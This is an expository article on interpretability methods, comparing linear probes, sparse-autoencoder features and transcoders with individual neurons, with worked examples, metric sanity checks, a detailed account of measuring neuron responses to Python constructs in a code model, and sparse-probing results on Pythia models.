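# Checking linear probes and sparse-autoencoder features against individual neurons in artificial networks

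## Neurons, probes and dictionary features, and three ways to compare them

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights of those layers, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out. They can study the network's individual units, called neurons, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second model on the network's internal activity. The two most common kinds are the linear probe, which predicts a chosen property (such as whether a text is in French), and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits the activity into a large set of learned features.

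Linear probes and sparse autoencoders have trained weights of their own, so their results depend on those weights as well as on the network being studied. One way to check a result is to compare it with individual neurons. Researchers disagree about whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis, but the comparison is useful either way.

### What an MLP layer computes

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which contains the neurons and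 processes each token separately.

Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector that enters the MLP at one token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula, which splits into two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands $x$ into a longer vector. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simple example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output projection $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the length of $x$, giving $m$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Each coordinate of $a$ is a neuron, and its value on a given token is that neuron's activation.

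Each neuron has read weights (its row of $W_{\text{in}}$) and write weights (its column of $W_{\text{out}}$). Take a neuron with read weights (1, −1) and bias −1. On the residual vector (3, 1), it computes 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the layer adds the neuron's write weights, multiplied by 1, to the residual stream. On (1, 3), the sum is −3, ReLU turns it into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 3, use a gated version, where the activation is the product of two terms and only one of them passes through the nonlinearity. Each neuron in these models has two sets of read weights, but still one activation and one set of write weights.

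The coordinates of $m$ and $x$ are easy to confuse with neurons. Each coordinate of $m$ is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer. Each coordinate of $x$ is the sum of contributions from the token's starting vector and the earlier layers. Confusing these coordinates with neurons can leave the neurons out of a comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on circuits (small sets of components that account for a behaviour) compared learned features with the coordinates of $m$ instead of the neurons.

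### Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A linear probe takes a vector $h$ of activations from any one of these places and predicts a property from it. For a property with several possible values the formula is

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no property a single weight vector $w$ is enough, and the probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced probes as a general tool, compared them to thermometers: a probe takes a reading at one place and leaves the network as it was. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Somebody has to label the data first, however, and a probe finds only properties that a researcher thought of. Where it succeeds, as Sharkey, Batson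 and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it, the concept now has a location, namely the vector $w$.

An SAE needs no labels. It has an encoder, which computes a long vector $f$ of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

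Here $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activation, so only a few entries of $f$ are nonzero on any one token. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of dictionary feature $j$, and $f_j$ is its activation. An SAE usually has several times as many features as $h$ has coordinates; the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B had eight times as many.

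Penalizing the *number* of active features would express the aim more directly, but the derivative of that penalty is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Researchers also fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns, without making $f$ any sparser. A newer variant, the top-$k$ SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. In every variant, each feature has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that gives its direction, and the two can differ.

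A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. The transcoder's features therefore substitute for the neurons' computation.

### Two neurons and three concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and concept A produces the activity (1, 0), B produces (0, 1), and C produces (1, 1). Neuron 1 is active for both A and C, so it is polysemantic if A and C are unrelated. (Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour associated with both concepts.) The layer stores three concepts in two dimensions, which is called superposition.

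Now the layer's activity is (1, 1). It may mean C alone, or A together with B. The neurons cannot decide the matter, because their values are the same in both cases. An SAE decides it by assuming that few concepts are present at once. One that does so for this layer, leaving aside the rule about unit length, has three features:

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \quad f_B = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1), \quad f_C = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

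On (1, 0) only $f_A$ is active, on (0, 1) only $f_B$, and on (1, 1) only $f_C$. The reconstruction is perfect each time, even when (1, 1) came from text that contained A and B rather than C. In that case the reading is false, but the error does not show up in the training loss. The penalty also favours the false reading. With columns of length one, the penalty for describing (1, 1) as A plus B is 1 + 1 = 2, while the penalty for a single feature along the diagonal is about 1.41. If A and B often occur together, the penalty therefore favours a diagonal feature whether or not any concept C exists. Determining what (1, 1) means requires looking outside the two neurons, at the text that produced it or at what later layers do with it.

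*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that one activation vector has several possible reconstructions when concepts are less sparse than the superposition requires. In some arrangements, the information is lost outright. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three concepts in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one concept occurs, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If all three occur with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish that state from one in which no concept occurs.

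How well a concept can be recovered also depends on the kind of readout. In another of their examples, the value of one dimension is one concept minus another. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of inputs, a ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each, but the best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the concept is present.

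The nonlinearity gives a reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, the neuron axes differ from all other directions, and Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. In the residual stream, by contrast, one could rotate every vector and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the model's outputs, so its coordinates should have no special meaning. In practice they are not quite arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic provisionally traced this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update of each coordinate separately. Even where there is a privileged basis, it only encourages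 concepts to line up with neurons, and many do not.

A neuron can be polysemantic without the network using superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts that lie exactly on two neuron axes and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but the two directions are still at right angles, so they are not in superposition. A network can also use superposition while each concept has a neuron to itself within its own kind of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one property of Python code and one property of romance novels.

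The best direct evidence for superposition comes from small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to pass five artificial concepts of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the concepts were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues consider superposition still a hypothesis for large language models, and add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

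### Alike in weights, in activity and in effect

A readout and a neuron can resemble each other in their weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two-neuron layer, C's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each neuron. In a space of several thousand dimensions two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3, which looks weak, is far from chance.

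The cosine can only compare vectors from the same space. If a probe or an SAE works on the neuron activations $a$, neuron $i$ is one axis of that space, and its cosine with a learned direction is the direction's $i$-th entry divided by the direction's length. A transcoder feature, like a neuron, reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so researchers can compare both of its vectors with the neuron's read and write weights, and in some cases they find a near copy. They can compare a probe on the residual stream with the write weights of neurons in earlier layers, which may have produced the probe's direction, and with the read weights of neurons in later layers, which may respond to it.

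Similarity in activity means that two numbers rise and fall together over many tokens, so it doesn't require a shared space. Correlation measures this for two graded quantities. When one side is a yes-or-no label, researchers often use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both measures depend heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose A, B, C and "none of these" each make up a quarter of the inputs. Neuron 1 then has an AUC of 0.83 as a detector of C, because it doesn't distinguish C from A. If the texts with A are removed, its AUC rises to 1 and it looks like a dedicated C neuron. Sharkey and colleagues recount a similar case from a study of the language model BERT, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending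 on which dataset supplied the examples.

The remaining kind of likeness is in effect, and to measure it one has to interfere with the network while it runs. Such an intervention takes several forms:

- *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.
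- *Patching* replaces an activation with the one from another input. If one runs "the capital of France is" and patches in an activation from "the capital of Italy is", a shift from "Paris" towards "Rome" shows that this component carries part of the difference. The test is blind to whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.
- *Steering* adds activity, typically a multiple of some direction, to push the output one way.

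In each case the effect is the difference in some measure $M$ between the normal run and the altered one:

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

For instance, after "The parents", $M$ might be the score (logit) the model gives to "are" minus the score it gives to "is".

Ablating a neuron changes one coordinate of $a$, while ablating a direction usually changes many, which has side effects. In the two-neuron layer, removing everything along C's direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), as intended. But removing the same direction from A's activity, (1, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5). This damages A as well and gives neuron 2 a negative value, which no ReLU neuron can have. A change in the output after this kind of ablation therefore does not show that C was the cause.

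None of the three kinds of likeness guarantees the others. In an example layer, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 when the subject of the sentence is a plural noun and 0 otherwise, and it raises the score of "are". Neuron 2 reads the same thing but writes in a direction that no later layer uses. Neuron 3 has the same read and write weights as neuron 1, but its bias is so low that it is never active. Neuron 4 detects the subject "you" from a separate direction of the residual stream and also raises the score of "are".

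| Compared with neuron 1 | Read weights (cosine) | Write weights (cosine) | Activity | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | identical | no change |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | never active | no change |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 1 | never active together | "are" loses score, but in other sentences |

A probe for plural subjects that relied on neuron 2 alone would reach an AUC of 1, even though the network would perform just as well without that neuron. The choice of intervention also matters. Ablating neuron 3 has no effect, but steering it up to 1 raises "are" exactly as neuron 1 does.

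Features in trained dictionaries show the same kind of split between weights and activity. In a problem called absorption, a feature for words that start with S points in much the same direction as a probe for that property, but it does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word includes part of the starts-with-S direction. This mismatch in activity occurs only on certain words, so an average over many tokens can hide it.

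### What is in doubt about an exact readout

Anyone who has a network's weights can run the same text through it again and obtain every neuron's activation, up to rounding. A probe's score or a feature's activation is calculated from those activations, so it is free of the measurement error that can blur a recording of a brain. It also cannot contain any information about the input that the activations lacked. Alain and Bengio make the same point about a network's layers, using the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ has no more information about $X$ than $Y$ has.

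The form of the information changes from one layer to the next, and from the activations to a readout. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains all the same information, but only the picture helps a person recognize the lion in time to run. A readout can likewise turn information into a convenient form that no part of the network uses.

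So the doubt is about what a reading means and what role, if any, it has in the computation. Knowing exactly how a reading is computed does little to establish its meaning. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point are both exact functions of the same activations, yet Barez and colleagues report that they often share fewer than half of their features. The features of one SAE also do not capture all of the activity. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment with a dictionary of 16 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4. When the reconstruction replaced the true activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

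Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, and the three comparisons are relevant to different levels. High correlation or AUC supports the claim that a concept is accessible, meaning that some stated kind of decoder can recover its value. A match in direction is relevant to identification, which requires finding the directions that the network uses. Cosine similarity can establish identification only where those directions are known. An intervention supports the claim that the network uses the feature, if the output changes by the supposed route. The highest level requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

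## How a single neuron's response to a concept is measured

Comparing a probe or a dictionary feature with a neuron helps only if we know what the neuron responds to. The neuron's activation on one token can be measured exactly, but a statement such as "this neuron responds to `for` loops" covers many inputs, so it depends on which inputs the researcher chose and on the formula that turns activations into a score.

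### Scores for the match between a neuron and a concept

Most scores start from two lists over the same inputs: the neuron's activation on each one, and a label for whether the concept is present. *Network Dissection* (2017) used such a score on image classifiers, where the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, which produces a map of activations over the whole picture. The method compares this map with the region of the picture that annotators marked as showing a concept, such as a colour or an object. The score is the intersection over union:

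$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the channel is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where at least one of the two holds}}$$

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), which reused the method, counts a channel as active only on the top 0.5% of its activations, and as a detector of the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. At an IoU of 0.04, two equally large regions share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is low and unexplained, and that overlap doesn't show whether removing the channel would change how the network handles the concept. *Network Dissection* reports that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the qualitative results.

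Other studies use correlation, AUC or the difference between the neuron's average activation with and without the concept. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) apply two sanity checks to 18 such metrics. They start from a neuron whose correct label they know, or whose best label they have found, and damage that label. In the missing-labels test, they delete half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random positives until the number doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A usable metric should give the damaged label a lower score than the original.

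To see how a metric can fail, suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 texts out of 10,000 that contain a concept, and 0 on the rest.

| Label | IoU | Correlation | AUC | Difference in average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 texts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing (50 texts) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Twice as many (200 texts) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When half of the positive labels are missing, AUC and the difference in averages hardly change, because the 50 mislabelled texts are few compared with the 9,900 true negatives. The drop is smaller for rarer concepts.

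Tests on real neurons showed the same pattern. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng counted a metric as passing a test if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. In the missing-labels test, AUC in the form used here fell for only 53% of neurons and the difference in averages for 60%, against 94% for IoU and 99% for correlation. If the neuron's activity supplies the yes-or-no answer and the concept supplies the score, AUC passes this test but fails the other. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but is sensitive to the neuron's average activation, which has nothing to do with the concept.

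The choice of inputs can make a good metric unreliable. Many studies look mainly at the inputs that activate a neuron most, partly because labelling everything is expensive. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew half of their inputs from those that activated the neuron most and half at random, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Strongly activating inputs show which concepts they have in common, but not how often the neuron stays inactive when those concepts are present.

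The images that activate a neuron most strongly account for little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. On average, the 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a channel's total effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images alone would not have shown its response to the animals.

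### A neuron's response in units of its own spread

These scores are reported without a noise level, so a score of 0.4 on one set of texts might be 0.3 or 0.5 on the next. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tries to supply one. Its numbers are provisional because it is a single-author preprint about one model and has not yet been replicated on a second. It describes every step of the measurement, including several that went badly.

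The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, or 147,456 in all. The concepts are Python constructs, which include pieces of grammar such as the `for` loop and built-in names such as `len`. A parser can detect whether a construct is present, which removes most of the doubt about labels. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs.

The prompts come from a generator. With a handful of hand-written examples, a researcher fixes the variable names, the nesting and everything else without saying so. With passages from real code, none of these things is under control. The generator instead holds the construct fixed and draws the rest at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. It makes three sets, here for the `for` loop:

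- *Set A* has the construct in its role, as in `for item in orders:` followed by a body.
- *Set B* has the same token outside that role, for instance in the comment `# wait for reply`, in a string or as part of a name. Some prompts use it in its other grammatical role, the comprehension, as in `[x for x in rows]`.
- *Set C* is ordinary code, generated without any construct in mind.

Sets A and B each have 720 prompts per construct, with eight basic shapes of the construct each placed in 90 different surroundings. Set B, like a control task for a probe, is used to measure how much of the response the token alone explains.

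Wilam takes each neuron's activation at the construct's first token, here `for`. OpenCoder processes code from left to right, so this activation can depend only on the token and the code before it, not on the loop's variable or body. The measurement therefore captures the response to the opening of a loop. The preceding code is enough to distinguish this `for` from one in a comment, which would have a `#` before it on the line.

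Raw activations are hard to compare, since one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens. Wilam therefore restates each activation $x$ as

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and the spread of that neuron's activation on set C at the same kind of position. There are 20 kinds of position: four classes of token (keyword, identifier, symbol, and newline or indent) in each fifth of the prompt. The neuron's entry for the construct is then

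$$\pi = \text{mean of } z \text{ over A} \;-\; \text{mean of } z \text{ over B}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation at keywords is usually 3, with a spread of 0.25. If it averages 3.6 on loops and 3.1 on other uses of `for`, its $z$ values are 2.4 and 0.4, and its entry is the difference, 2. With a spread of 10, the same raw difference of 0.5 would give an entry of 0.05. The list of all 147,456 entries is the construct's profile, and Wilam calls the 7,373 neurons with the largest entries (the top 5%) its carriers.

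The choice of unit affects the result. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position, the new carrier sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their members with the original ones. For many constructs, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between carrier sets from two independent sets of prompts. The unit also changes during training, because the neurons' ordinary spread shrinks. Between the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and the last, the standardised profile grew for 144 of the 169 constructs that Wilam went on to analyse, while the raw response shrank for 148. Wilam therefore measures response size in raw activations and uses $z$ only to identify the neurons.

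A profile entry is a difference between two averages, the kind of score that missing labels barely changed in the calculation above. Using equal numbers of prompts in A and B removes the problem of rare concepts, but a neuron can still be a carrier of a construct without being specific to it. Set B contains only uses of the token `for`, so a neuron that responds to the start of any statement will be active on A and quiet on most of B, and will get a high entry for `for` loops. Wilam (2026) reports in a companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model*, that two constructs share a median of 13% of their carriers, where chance would give 5%, and that three neurons are carriers of all 169 constructs.

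### The noise unit and the nine checks

To find the noise level, Wilam draws sets A and B twice, with the same basic shapes in new surroundings, and computes a profile from each draw. The distance between the two profiles is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. The median cosine over the 188 constructs is 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. This distance, computed for each construct, is its noise unit, and Wilam expresses other changes in the profile as multiples of it. Because both draws share their eight shapes, the unit leaves out the variation that other shapes would bring, and it is too small to serve as a margin of error. For confidence intervals, Wilam resamples the shapes instead.

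A profile must pass two null tests before it counts as a measurement. One test shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts and computes a profile from the scrambled sets. The other compares two halves of the same set. Neither test compares sets that differ systematically, so the size of the resulting profile shows what chance alone produces. The other seven checks do not pass or fail the method as a whole, but their results limit what one can conclude.

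| Check | Result on the final checkpoint | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels (gate) | real profile a median 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile, at least 7.2 times | none; passed, but run on only 31 constructs |
| Two halves of one set (gate) | median 12.8 times, at least 6.0 times | the same |
| Agreement of two draws | median cosine 0.986, lowest 0.742 | the least repeatable constructs |
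| Number of prompts | a median of 56 prompts gives a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile | none at 720 prompts |
| Prompt length | a median 2.4% of neurons are sensitive, but over 5% for eight statements | no comparison across lengths for those eight |
| Changed mixture of prompts | the profile moves by a median of 2.34 noise units | no comparison across different mixtures |
| Width of intervals | right at the median, too narrow for 33 constructs, by up to a factor of 7 | wider intervals for those 33 |
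| Same neighbouring constructs in A and B | not met for the eight compound statements | their profiles include the neighbours' effect |
| Minimum value for $\sigma_0$ | moves the profile by a median of 0.004 noise units | almost none |

The null tests rule out sampling noise, but they don't show that the construct's role causes the difference between A and B. They compare the size of the profile only in the twelfth layer, and a real profile will beat shuffled labels if A and B differ systematically in any way. This limit applies even to a margin as large as 10.7.

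The check on neighbouring constructs tests whether nearby statements could explain the response instead. Real code puts certain statements near a loop, and the generator was supposed to give A and B the same share of them, to within 0.15. The largest gap exceeded that limit for all eight compound statements, which include `for`, `if`, `while` and `try`, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Wilam could correct for this only for `for` and `with`, where the correction moved the profile by 2.95 and 5.50 noise units, respectively.

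A construct's measured profile depends on the mixture of surroundings in which the construct appears. Changing the proportions of those surroundings moves a typical profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts does, and only four of the 188 constructs stay within one noise unit. The new and original profiles are still clearly related, with a cosine of about 0.91, but a profile of the `for` loop applies only to a stated population of code. Wilam tested a designed mixture and left a natural one for a later recording. OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data, so it is unknown how far public Python files differ from the code the model was trained on.

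The table omits two further restrictions. First, 19 constructs were excluded beforehand because the tokenizer does not give them the same first token in at least 80% of prompts, which leaves the 169. The excluded constructs include function definitions, class definitions, assignments and calls, which are among the most common in Python. Second, Wilam had to repeat four checks, including both null tests, because the software had matched activations to the wrong prompts. The repeat raised the margin over scrambled labels from 10.1 to 10.7 and the other margin from 9.6 to 12.8.

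### The `for` loop

For the `for` loop, the profiles from the two draws have a cosine of 0.984 at the end of training. The cosine is 0.427 in a copy of the model with random weights, so most of the agreement comes from training. Random weights give higher agreement for other constructs, typically about 0.71. The two sets of carriers share 87% of their members, which is the most one could expect from any two measurements of this loop. The carriers are spread over all 24 layers and account for about half of the profile's squared length.

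The loop is also one of the constructs with the most restrictions. Lengthening the code that precedes the loop changes the response of 49% of its neurons. Part of this effect comes from the unit of measurement, because a longer prompt moves the loop into a later fifth, which changes $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. With the unit held constant, 31% of the neurons still change their response. Correcting for neighbouring constructs changes the profile, but the list of carriers stays the same to within the noise.

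Wilam then tested whether the carriers follow the token or its role. The token `for` opens a loop and also appears inside comprehensions. Measured separately, these two roles share 25% to 27% of their carriers, which is five times chance but less than a third of the possible 87%. The two roles of `if`, as a statement and within an expression, also share 27%. The design lowers the measured overlap somewhat, because subtracting set B removes much of the response to the token itself, and set B for the loop includes some comprehensions. The two roles therefore share about a quarter of what remains after that subtraction.

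The reverse comparison keeps the role fixed and changes the token. It is possible because OpenCoder has separate tokens for an indented `for` and a `for` at the start of a line, and their starting vectors are almost unrelated (cosine 0.056). The neurons that carry the role overlap by 49% between the two tokens, compared with the roughly 84% that repeated measurement would allow. The neurons that carry a role therefore depend partly on the token.

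### Removing the carriers

The measurements so far use only neurons' activity. To test for an effect on the output, Wilam set all the carriers of a construct to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose at positions where the construct's grammar constrains the next token, such as the colon that must follow `for x in y`. Only 16 constructs have such positions. Wilam compared the results with those from zeroing random sets of 7,373 neurons.

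At the end of training, removing the carriers raises the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70). An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by a further third. The effect varies widely between constructs, and for `try` the extra loss is 5.95 nats, enough to destroy the prediction. Removing the carriers does more damage than removing the average random set for 14 of the 16 constructs, but more than all 320 random sets for only 8. The evidence is therefore good for the constructs as a group but missing for about half of them individually. Because the control removes random neurons rather than another construct's carriers, the experiment doesn't establish how much of the damage is specific to the construct.

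The list of carriers is valid only for the checkpoint at which it was made. Wilam's companion paper follows the 169 constructs from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, and all 169 carrier sets were still changing at the end. Only 14% of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at 2 trillion, and removing the 84-billion-token set from the final model did no more harm than removing random neurons could. Yet the loss had been flat since 84 billion tokens at most of the positions where the grammar constrains the next token. A readout that matched one neuron at one checkpoint may therefore match a different neuron at another, even if the model's predictions look the same.

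### Why a probe's accuracy cannot rank the constructs

Wilam also trained linear probes to separate A from B at the construct's first token, testing each probe only on prompts whose basic shape was absent from its training data. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.50, which is chance. On the residual stream, the median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.653 in the untrained model, 0.998 at the first checkpoint, and 0.999 both at 84 billion tokens and at the end of training. Depending on the checkpoint, 145 to 148 of the constructs reached at least 0.99.

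A score this close to its maximum cannot be used to rank 169 constructs or track one of them through training. AUC doesn't help, as its median is 1.000 at every trained checkpoint tested. A harder task doesn't help either. Distinguishing a loop's `for` from a comprehension's also gives a median of 0.999, although the two roles share only a quarter of their carriers. Probes also score near the maximum on models other than OpenCoder. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) lists probe accuracies between 97.6% and 99.7% in a study of Qwen and DeepSeek code models.

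The task largely explains the probe's perfect accuracy. The text just before the token usually reveals the answer, and a probe needs only one direction along which the two sets separate. Perfect accuracy therefore means that the distinction can be read from the activations, but it doesn't measure how many neurons carry the distinction or how strongly.

Some of the contrast between linear probes and single-neuron measurements comes from comparing a probe's accuracy with a neuron-by-neuron profile. A probe also has a margin, the distance of a test prompt from its decision boundary, and the median margin does change during training, from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 at 84 billion tokens and 14.8 at the end. The two methods are also mathematically close, since multiplying the profile by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the weight vector of a mass-mean probe, a type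 of linear probe. Wilam objects that probes do not identify the neurons that carry a property. A probe's accuracy does not show which neurons these are, but a probe trained on neuron activations also has a weight for every neuron in the layer.

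## Sparse probing: finding the neurons behind a probe

A linear probe on a layer of 6,144 neurons has 6,144 weights, normally all nonzero. The neurons with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that carry the concept, because each weight depends on what the other neurons do. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, plus random noise, and neuron 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe is $a_1 - a_2$, because the subtraction cancels the noise. Neuron 2's weight is as large in magnitude as neuron 1's, although neuron 2 alone detects the concept with an AUC of only 0.5.

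Duplicate neurons cause the opposite problem. If a hundred neurons are exact copies, a probe can divide weight among them in any way without changing its predictions. The usual penalty on squared weights spreads the weight evenly, so each copy gets a hundredth of it and none stands out.

### From thousands of weights to one neuron

A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. The simplest way to build one has three steps:

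1. Score each neuron separately, for example by the difference between its average activation with and without the concept.
2. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores.
3. Train a new probe on those $k$ neurons and test it on examples that played no part in the first two steps.

Retraining in step 3 is necessary because the old weights were fitted with all the other neurons available. Researchers repeat the procedure for smaller and smaller $k$. If accuracy stays high down to $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept on that dataset.

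Finding the best set of $k$ neurons is much harder than ranking them. A layer of 6,144 neurons has nearly 39 billion sets of three, and scoring neurons individually would miss neuron 2 in the example above, which is useful only alongside neuron 1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the term "sparse probing" and proposed two better searches. One trains a series of probes and drops the neurons with the smallest weights each time. The other finds a provably optimal set, but is practical only for small $k$. Both start by discarding neurons whose average activation hardly differs between the two classes, so they would probably miss neuron 2 as well, and the second search's set is provably optimal only among the neurons that remain.

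A drop in accuracy at small $k$ has more than one explanation. If one neuron detects athletes poorly but several together detect them well, the concept may be in superposition, or the layer may have one neuron for each sport. Detecting living female soccer players may also take several neurons because the layer has separate ones for "is alive", "is female" and "plays soccer". The neurons for separate sports are fairly easy to recognize, because only one of them is active for each athlete. Gurnee and colleagues found no such test for concepts that combine several properties.

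### What one neuron could detect in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for over 100 yes-or-no properties on seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. They scored the probes with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it detects. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is broader than the label or polysemantic. One neuron in the largest model, for instance, was active on all passive verbs but also on the prepositions next to them.

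In the early layers, the researchers looked for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For every compound word, many single neurons almost perfectly separated examples containing it from negative examples containing only one of its two words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons were also active on many unrelated phrases. For a neuron in the smallest model that detects "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations in a search of 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

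Such neurons can still identify a phrase together. If three neurons each have an activation of 1 on a hundred phrases and 0 on all others, and only "social security" activates all three, their activations add up to 3 on that phrase and at most 2 on any other. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed. They consider this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The neurons' weights suggest that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the layers, where large read weights and strongly negative biases occur together. An idealized model of superposition predicts this combination, so the evidence is indirect and depends on that model being right.

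They also checked whether the neuron axes matter by repeating the compound-word test on random directions, each a combination of neurons. The 50 best neurons in a layer had higher F1 scores than the 50 best random directions. Anyone making a claim about single neurons should therefore show that those neurons outperform random directions.

In the middle layers, probes limited to one neuron ($k = 1$) found neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, Go code or patent documents. One was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, the same kind of ablation raised the loss by only 0.2%.

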